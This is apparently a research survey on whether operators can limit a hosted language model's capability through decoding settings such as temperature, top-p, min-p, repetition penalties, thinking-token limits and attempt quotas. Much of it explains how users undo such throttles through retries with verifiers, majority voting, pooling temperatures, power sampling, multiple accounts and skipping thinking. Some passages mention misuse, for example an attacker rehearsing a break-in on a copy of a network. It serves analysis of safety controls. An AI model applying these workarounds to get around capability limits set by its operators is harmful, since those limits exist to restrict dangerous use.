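Top-k, top-p and min-p all approach greedy decoding as they get stricter. A top-k of 1, a top-p close to zero or a min-p of 1 always picks the most likely token, apart from ties. Greedy decoding usually preserves accuracy and sometimes improves it. In La Rosa's tests on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.0 percent with greedy decoding and 39.7 percent with plain sampling at temperature 1. Gemma-3-12B did worse with greedy decoding, scoring 61.0 percent against 66.7 percent with sampling. Greedy decoding can also trap some reasoning models in loops, but an operator who tightened top-p to weaken a model would often get one that performed just as well or better.

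Loosening a rule only lets unlikely tokens back in. At its loosest setting, the rule discards nothing, which leaves plain sampling at the operator's chosen temperature. Plain sampling hardly hurts performance at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa compared four rules with plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, using six models that tolerate high temperatures. Almost every difference was within 3 points, and the largest gain from a rule was 3.3 points, although there were so few questions that the true gain could be as large as 9.

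These rules therefore can't do much to limit ability alone, but they can undo a limit based on temperature. On each of the four fragile models La Rosa tested, the best rule brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance would recover somewhat less. An operator who raised the temperature to weaken a model would also have to stop users from setting top-p, top-k and min-p.

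### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as producing better and more varied text than other sampling methods. Their main accuracy results came from testing Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
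| 1 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

The GPQA figures are weaker evidence that min-p preserves ability than they appear, because each question has four options and guessing scores 25 percent. Mistral 7B had little ability on these questions for a high temperature to take away, so min-p mostly preserved its ability to write a readable answer. The GSM8K figures are more informative. On that benchmark, min-p slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

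Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and rejected the claim that min-p is superior. In the original human study, people rated short stories for quality and variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of the total. They added these and ran 12 comparisons within the study's "high" diversity setting, where top-p and min-p discarded fewer tokens than in its "low" one. The comparisons covered two measures, three temperatures and two rival methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at temperature 3.

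They also ran nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each method. When every method had the same number of settings to try, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the others on two models. The two runs together took about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

The two papers mostly address different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked which method is best for someone who can choose the temperature, and so can avoid high ones. They accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit from min-p at high temperatures, where every method does worse. Under a throttle, the operator sets a high temperature that the user can't lower, so the relevant comparison is between methods at that temperature. There, min-p recovers accuracy, as La Rosa's later results also show.

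Newer methods recover more of the accuracy lost at high temperatures. In La Rosa's tests up to a temperature of 2.0, top-p delayed the collapse in half of the combinations of model and task, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it in all of them. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) presents a rule that uses the shape of the scores to choose which tokens to keep, so temperature doesn't affect the choice. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, Llama-3-70B scored 74.0 percent with top-p at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 10. With Min-k it scored 73.6 percent at temperature 10. At that temperature, the remaining tokens are almost equally likely to be drawn, so the rule must be leaving very few wrong ones at the steps that matter.

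### Penalties for repetition

Developers introduced penalties to stop models from repeating themselves. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, and the frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance:

z_i′ = z_i − α·[c_i > 0] − β·c_i

Here c_i is the number of times token i has appeared, α is the presence penalty and β is the frequency penalty. The bracket equals one if the token has appeared and zero otherwise.

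The frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, with no upper limit. With β at 0.3, a comma that has appeared 20 times loses 6 points from its score, which cuts its odds relative to an unused token by a factor of about 400. After 50 appearances, the factor is over three million. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so this penalty eventually rules out the most common words and symbols. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested it on two open-weight reasoning models with GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that it "fails dramatically even for low values". At a penalty of 0.3 and temperature zero, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then did the same with another.

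The repetition penalty, θ, divides a used token's score by θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if the score is negative. Adding the same number to every score would otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the penalty's effect, as Hollows (2026) explains in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. Suppose a used token has a score of 3, an unused one has 2, and θ is 1.3. The penalty lowers the used token's score to 2.3, which is still higher than 2. If every score were 10 points higher, the penalty would lower the used token's score from 13 to 10, below the unused token's 12.

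The share of used tokens with positive scores varies widely between real models. Hollows found that it was 17 percent in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same setting is effectively a different operation on each. No single value of θ could therefore be used to limit capability across models.

Repetition penalties harm code because its grammar requires repetition. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON, a data format full of brackets, commas and quotation marks, to fit 200 real-world specifications. The share of valid output was 97 percent with no penalty, 95.5 percent at a penalty of 1.1 and 23 percent at 1.3. At 1.3 the share also varied with the software, and in llama.cpp it ranged from 12 to 29 percent depending on how much of the preceding text the penalty covered. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a penalty of 1.1, the default in Ollama, lowered the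 model's success rate from 59 to 47 percent. An older study, *Optimizing Large Language Model Hyperparameters for Code Generation* (2024), found that the fewest programs failed to run when the frequency penalty was near zero, and that more failed at higher and lower values.

Mathematics also reuses the same expressions from line to line. A newer control called DRY penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of an earlier passage. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), DRY still lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Many of the additional failures were answers that reached the length limit. The same paper cites an earlier test in which Llama-3-70B scored 92.1 percent on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0 percent with DRY looking back only 1,024 tokens.

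Unlike top-p, a penalty can reduce accuracy at an ordinary temperature. But the loss depends on how repetitive the output has to be, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A penalty strong enough to break a harmless web page would probably have little effect on a short prose answer about a pathogen. A user could also weaken a frequency penalty by splitting a long task into separate requests, because its token counts would restart with each one.

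### Why greedy decoding is not exactly repeatable

Decoding settings can limit a model predictably only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. Even greedy decoding, which should be the easiest case because it involves no random draw, can produce different text from the same prompt.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, BF16, a common 16-bit format for running models, rounds 257 to 256. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of the additions depends on the batch's shape. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change a token's score. If the two best tokens are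 nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on the batch in 2025 as a main reason hosted models seem random to users. Hardware also affects outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 configurations that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. Benchmark accuracy varied substantially in BF16, moderately in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format), and hardly at all in 32-bit precision. An operator who calibrated a throttle on one set of machines would have to check it again on another.

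Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depends on the batch. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests at a total of 931 tokens a second. Making just one of them repeatable this way cut the total to about 415.

Some methods save compute by recalculating only when the top scores are close. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) redid the final step in 32-bit precision whenever the top two scores were close. On one type of chip, this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight or more. *MarginGate* (2026) restores identical output across batches by rechecking 18.6 percent of steps on Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1 percent on Qwen2.5-14B.

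Without such a fix, greedy decoding also can't guarantee that a second attempt will match the first. An operator might want that guarantee so that users would gain nothing by trying again. On a shared server, repeating a prompt will sometimes produce a different output when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and rewording the prompt can produce much more variety.

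## What repeated attempts recover

If decoding settings lower a model's accuracy on each attempt, a user who can make extra attempts and tell which one is right can still get a correct result, but it will take more attempts.

### How many attempts a throttle adds

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is

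1 − (1 − p)^k

To have a probability q of at least one success, a user needs ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, where p is the single-attempt accuracy. If a throttle cuts that accuracy from 60 to 20 percent, a user needs 14 attempts instead of 4 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

| Single-attempt accuracy | Attempts for a 95% chance | Average attempts until the first success |
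|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 14 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

A programmer with an automatic test suite can run attempts until one passes. If each attempt costs ten cents, a drop in accuracy from 60% to 20% triples the average cost of a working program, from 17 cents to 50.

Temperature is a poor way to control how many attempts a user needs, because small changes in it have large effects. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token answer, each right token has a probability of 99.99 percent at temperature 1. For a 95 percent chance of at least one answer with no wrong tokens, a user needs 2 attempts at temperature 1, 9 at 1.1, about 830 at 1.2 and nearly two billion at 1.3. An operator who wanted users to need a hundred times as many attempts as at temperature 1 would have to find a value between 1.1 and 1.2.

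### Measuring pass@k

The usual way of measuring pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. They generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no correct program. Putting the measured accuracy c/n into the simple formula instead gives a figure that is too low on average. For example, with 2 correct programs out of 10 and k = 5, the estimator gives 78 percent and the simple formula gives 67 percent. In the paper's tests, Codex solved 28.8 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2 percent with 100.

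The simple formula instead overestimates success if p is the average accuracy over a whole benchmark, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27 percent accuracy per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them. The success rates on individual problems imply only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

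More attempts eventually solve most of these, but slowly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that the same model found at least one correct answer to 98 percent of the problems in 10,000 attempts each. The paper also shows that on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the share left unsolved can fall as a power of the number of attempts, so each halving of that share takes the same multiple of attempts. The average price increase from a throttle can therefore be misleading. A user with an easy task pays a few cents more, while a user whose task the model could barely do before may need thousands of extra attempts.

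Newer models also gain a lot from retries. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 89.4 percent at least once in 20. Claude Opus 5, the best model in a single attempt, completed 66.5 percent. A user with 20 attempts and a way to check the results could complete more of these tasks with the much smaller Qwen model than with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.

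### When the verifier makes mistakes

These figures assume that the user recognises a correct answer. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and further attempts don't fix that. Let τ be the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Iyengar shows that if the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a correct one rises with the number of attempts towards a ceiling of

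τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

This ceiling depends on p, so an unreliable verifier preserves part of a throttle's effect however many attempts the user makes. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of wrong ones. The ceiling is 94 percent when single-attempt accuracy is 60 percent, and 71 percent when it is 20 percent. More than half of the 40-point drop therefore remains. If the verifier accepts only 1 percent of wrong answers, the ceilings are 99 and 96 percent, and the throttle has almost no lasting effect.

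In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem in programming. They took solutions that passed HumanEval's ordinary tests and ran them through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' solutions failed the larger set more often, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. If a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

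A throttled strong model may behave differently from a weak one. La Rosa found that high temperature mostly produces nonsense, which any test suite rejects, so f would stay low and retries would work well. A throttle that produced plausible but subtly wrong programs would be harder to get around, but also more dangerous for honest users, who might not notice the mistakes.

Using more verifiers has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

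### Voting without a verifier

A user with no verifier can still ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This is called majority voting, or self-consistency, although the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give.

Voting across repeated attempts can recover a right answer that the model rarely gives, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a decoding setting has cut accuracy to 20 percent, and the other 80 percent of attempts are spread evenly over 40 different wrong answers. In 50 attempts, the right answer gets about 10 votes and each wrong one about 1, so the right answer nearly always wins.

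If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, majority voting lowers accuracy. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 25 attempts is right 85 percent of the time. If a throttle lowers single-attempt accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only 15 percent of the time. The throttle therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points on a single attempt but by about 70 points with voting. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that when a wrong answer is the most common, the chance of recovering the right one shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows.

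Real benchmarks contain both kinds of question. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each MATH-500 problem. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time, and the vote was right on 45 percent of the problems. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. More than half of the attempts were right on only 20 percent of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes were on problems where the right answer won without a majority.

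Voting among repeated answers can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Bahuguna also tested whether agreement among the answers, or the model's uncertainty about its tokens, could show when to trust the vote. Neither method was noticeably better than voting every time.

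Whether a throttle works against repeated attempts depends on which kind of error the setting causes. Gibberish from a high temperature rarely produces the same wrong answer twice, so a vote among the readable answers should recover much of the loss. Voting would not correct a setting that made the model repeat one mistake, but such a setting would have to change which answer the model favours, not just add noise.

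### Pooling attempts from several temperatures

Repeated attempts can solve more problems when they use different temperatures than when they all use the same one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025), the largest study of this, tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Each model attempted every question 1,024 times at each temperature, except at 0, where it made one attempt. The questions came from two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the hardest level of MATH-500, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what characters in a story believe.

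In the plots for Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, in line with the flat averages Renze and Guven found. But the set of questions the model solved differed between temperatures. The table compares the share of questions solved at least once at temperature 0.6 with the share solved at least once at any temperature, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | 1,024 attempts at 0.6 | All temperatures pooled | Gain in points |
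|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 76.0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2% | 76.1% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8% | 57.2% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.7% | 54.9% | 9.2 |

The average gain was 7.3 points. Easy questions were solvable at every temperature, so the whole gain came from hard ones. One AIME problem is to count how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9.

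Pooling temperatures used about twelve times as many attempts as the baseline, so some of the gain could come from trying more often. If a model solves a question twice in 1,024 attempts, there is about a 14 percent chance that it won't solve it in another 1,024. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts per question on AIME 2025, all at a temperature of 0.7. The model produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and judged them to be lucky guesses. The extra attempts added no valid solutions, while pooling temperatures solved 6.67 percent more of the questions.

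That comparison is fair, but the difference is only two of the 30 questions on AIME 2025, for one model. The study shows that pooling many attempts at several temperatures beats pooling fewer attempts at a single temperature. It provides only limited evidence that the variety of temperatures, and not just the number of attempts, explains the improvement.

In a separate test with Qwen3's thinking mode on, pooling also let the 4B model match a version that had received further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each model solved 27 of the 30 questions at least once, although not the same 27.

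Users can pool attempts in this way only if they control the temperature, which the newest closed models don't allow. Fixing the temperature therefore puts some of a model's ability out of reach, but mainly for people willing to make thousands of attempts at one problem. Wu and colleagues found little difference between temperatures when the number of attempts was small.

### Why the best temperature can rise with the number of attempts

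Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. They attributed this to the greater variety of answers at higher temperatures, since pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that if attempts are independent, variety alone can't explain why the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises whenever p rises, so the temperature that is best for one attempt at a task is also best for a hundred. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with the number of attempts only if temperature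 affects some tasks differently from others.

In one of Jeong's examples, half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15t. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 has these effects:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, one attempt | 60% | 40% |
| Hard tasks, one attempt | 25% | 35% |
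| All tasks, one attempt | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| All tasks, ten attempts | 97.2% | 99.0% |

A user with ten attempts and a verifier would get slightly more from the model at the higher temperature, although an operator who looked only at single-attempt accuracy would conclude that this setting weakened it. Temperature can therefore fail the monotonicity test even in a range where single-attempt accuracy steadily falls. Jeong also gives an example in which the best temperature falls as attempts increase, so whether more attempts favor a higher or lower temperature depends on the tasks.

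### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Some decoding methods raise a model's single-attempt accuracy, rather than only restoring accuracy lost to restrictive settings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced power sampling, which favours complete answers to which the model assigns high probability. The method aims to draw each answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability of the whole answer and α is greater than one.

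A low temperature does something similar to power sampling, but one token at a time, and the results can be very different. Suppose an answer has two tokens. Starting with A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 percent, and starting with B leads to three answers with 20 percent each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step. Because B has the larger total, this lowers the chance of the likeliest answer, the one through A, from 40 to 31 percent. Power sampling instead squares the probabilities of complete answers, which gives 0.16 for the answer through A and 0.04 for each of the other three, so the chance of the likeliest answer rises to 57 percent.

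No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, and keeps the new one with a chance that depends on the ratio, corrected for how easily the model writes each version.
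4. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du tested this with α = 4 on small open-weight models and compared it with low-temperature sampling and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
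| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points Qwen gained on MATH-500. The rest still shows that a model's weights can support better answers than it ordinarily gives. Models that have had extensive reinforcement learning would probably gain less, since that training also concentrates probability on likely answers.

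In this experiment, power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Later methods are more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated revisions and cuts the waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) matches or exceeds the accuracy of the revision method and runs up to 17.6 times as fast. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) keeps the revisions but runs two versions side by side, one that explores widely and one that favours likely text, and occasionally swaps their drafts.

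These methods need no verifier, but they need the probability of every token and the ability to restart the model from any point in its text. Anyone running an open-weight model has both. A company that hosts a closed model can block power sampling by withholding log probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. Withholding them also blocks a simpler method from the Codex paper, in which Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a fine-tuned Codex and chose the one with the highest average log probability. The chosen program was correct for 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 37.7 percent for a single attempt.

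### Actions that cannot be undone

Pass@k applies only when a failed attempt leaves the world as it was. Li and colleagues had to restore every database before each attempt, because otherwise a mistaken refund in one attempt would have changed the task for the next. A company's live systems can't be reset this way. For someone who gets only one attempt, single-attempt accuracy is the right measure, and a throttle has its full effect.

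In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough to recover only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. They also note that an agent restored from a saved copy may repeat actions it took earlier, including payments.

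This limit matters for some kinds of misuse. A failed break-in may alert the people defending a network, who can then fix the weakness before the next attempt. But an attacker who can build a copy of the target can practise on it as often as the budget allows, and attack the real system only after the method works.

### Long tasks

Retrying a long task from the beginning quickly becomes impractical as accuracy on each step falls. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a throttle lowers accuracy on each step from 99 to 90 percent. The chance of completing the whole task falls from 37 percent to about 1 in 38,000. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the user needs 7 runs without the throttle and about 113,000 with it.

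The throttle has almost no effect if the user can check each step before moving on. When only failed steps are repeated, the task takes an average of 101 step attempts without the throttle and 111 with it, an increase of about a tenth. A throttle's protection against a long task therefore depends mostly on whether the user can divide the task into steps and check them.

Voting at each step can sometimes replace the check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. If the model gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a four-vote lead selects the right answer about 99.98 percent of the time and takes about five votes per step. At that rate, the model completes all 100 steps correctly 98 percent of the time. The required lead grows only with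 the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

Step-by-step voting works only if there is no step where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. *LEAD* (2026) tested it on the puzzle Checkers Jumping, in which errors concentrate on a few hard steps. On those steps, the models kept giving the same wrong move, and more votes did not help.

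### Limits on the number of attempts

An operator can also limit how many times a user tries. The throttle that cuts single-attempt accuracy from 60 to 20 percent, a drop of 40 points, cuts the chance of success with five attempts and a perfect verifier from 99 to 67 percent, a drop of 32 points. With 14 attempts, the drop is only about 4 points. A throttle that is weak alone can therefore be quite strong when combined with a strict quota.

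For agents, a limit on the length of each attempt can matter more than a limit on the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures success under both limits, allowing k attempts of at most T rounds each, where a round is one action and the response to it. If a task requires ten web searches, each depending on the one before, no number of five-round attempts will complete it unless the user can carry the findings from one attempt to the next.

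Quotas apply to each account, though, and one person may be able to open several. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being correct, 14 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and three accounts limited to five attempts each allow 15. A quota tight enough to prevent this would also stop ordinary customers from retrying, which they would have more reason to do if the model were throttled.

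## Fixed limits on thinking tokens

An operator can limit how many thinking tokens a model uses in each attempt, instead of limiting the number of attempts. Within a certain range, lowering this limit steadily reduces accuracy on hard questions. Above that range the limit has almost no effect, and below it a user can get better results by having the model skip thinking entirely.

### How budget forcing works

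A reasoning model writes its thinking, then a marker that ends the thinking, then its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls the length of the thinking by inserting or blocking that marker.

To shorten the thinking:

1. The program counts tokens from the start of the thinking block.
2. When the count reaches the limit, the program inserts the end marker, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:".
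3. The model continues from there, so it writes an answer based on whatever reasoning it has completed.

To lengthen the thinking:

1. The program detects that the model is about to write the end marker.
2. It blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait" instead.
3. The model continues from that word, often by rechecking its work. The program can repeat this as many times as the operator likes.

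Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked examples to make the reasoning model s1-32B. Blocking the marker that ends the model's thinking and adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or two more of the 30 questions. The gains levelled off by about the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

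Some servers end the thinking less abruptly. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the software for that model inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a line break after the limit, or after 500 more tokens if no line break appears. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a program that makes the marker more likely once the model has used about 95 percent of its limit, and inserts it at the limit if the model hasn't produced it by then.

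A model may not respond properly to an inserted marker unless its developer has trained it to. Before NVIDIA trained Nemotron Nano 2 on examples with truncated thinking, the model often wrote a longer answer when the limit cut its thinking short, and sometimes kept thinking after the marker. The training stopped both behaviors. Without such training, a limit on thinking tokens moves some of the reasoning into the answer instead of preventing it.

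### Stated limits, enforced limits and caps on total output

An operator could tell the model its limit in the prompt. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried this, s1-32B stayed within the limit in 40 percent of test runs, compared with 100 percent when the program enforced it. The model could not count its tokens reliably. The researchers also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, with each step meant to take about 100 tokens. When the model had fewer steps, it made each one longer, so the total hardly changed.

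A cap on total output is also enforceable, but the model may reach it before answering. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compares a cap of 16,384 tokens on the whole output with the same cap plus a limit of 13,000 tokens on thinking. Adding the thinking limit raised accuracy from 80.3 to 82.8 percent on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, and from 67.5 to 70.3 percent on VideoMME, which tests understanding of video. The limit left room for an answer, and the report suggests that it also stopped repetitive loops and needlessly long reasoning.

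Some small models hardly work without a limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes kept reasoning indefinitely, and scored close to zero on benchmarks without a limit. Its tests limited every thinking model to 32,000 tokens. A generous limit would therefore improve such a model, even if an operator imposed it to weaken the model.

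### What a tight limit costs

*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a clear accuracy curve for a 38-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The curve is for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

| Token limit | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2K | 67.7% |
| 4K | 72.3% |
| 8K | 75.2% |
| 16K | 76.0% |

Tightening the limit from 16K to 4K tokens lowers the score by less than 4 points, while tightening it from 4K to 1,024 lowers it by almost 11. The average response without a tight limit was 1,272 tokens, so the small gains above 4K must come from a minority of questions that need much more reasoning than the rest.

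With a limit of 1,024 or 2K tokens, the model did worse than with no thinking. The report defines the limit as the maximum number of tokens during generation, so the limit may have applied to the answer as well as the thinking. If so, some responses at 1,024 tokens would have ended before the model stated an answer.

Either way, if users can turn thinking off, a thinking limit can remove only the ability that thinking adds. Responses without thinking averaged 263 tokens, well within the tightest limit, so a user who turned thinking off would score about 68.9 percent instead of 61.6. The 1,024-token limit would then lower the model's ability by about 7 points instead of 14.

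Skipping the thinking can work well on other tasks too. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a method that fills the thinking block with a sentence saying the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to its solution. At equal token budgets, this method did better than budget-forced thinking.

Making a model think more briefly also lowers accuracy much less than cutting its thinking off. In another test, the Skywork team blocked words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The average response shrank to 1,040 tokens, but accuracy fell only to 74.1 percent. The model could still finish its reasoning on each question and use more tokens where it needed them.

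On harder problems, a limit can have a larger effect. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested s1-32B and R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 60 AIME problems. They used both forms of budget forcing, adding "Wait" if a model tried to stop early and inserting the end marker at the limit.

| Thinking tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
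| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1-32B's accuracy roughly doubled between 500 and 12,000 tokens. Half of that gain came in the first 3,000 to 4,000.

### Why cut-off reasoning gives worse answers

A simple formula shows how a limit lowers accuracy. Let F(b) be the share of questions on which the model finishes thinking within b tokens, a its accuracy when it finishes, and g its accuracy when the limit forces an answer out of unfinished reasoning. Overall accuracy is then

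A(b) = a·F(b) + g·(1 − F(b))

Suppose the model gets 80 percent of questions right when it finishes thinking (a), 30 percent when the limit forces it to answer early (g), and 60 percent without thinking. Thinking then beats no thinking only if the limit lets the model finish on more than 60 percent of the questions. If it finishes on fewer, the forced answers bring its overall accuracy below 60 percent.

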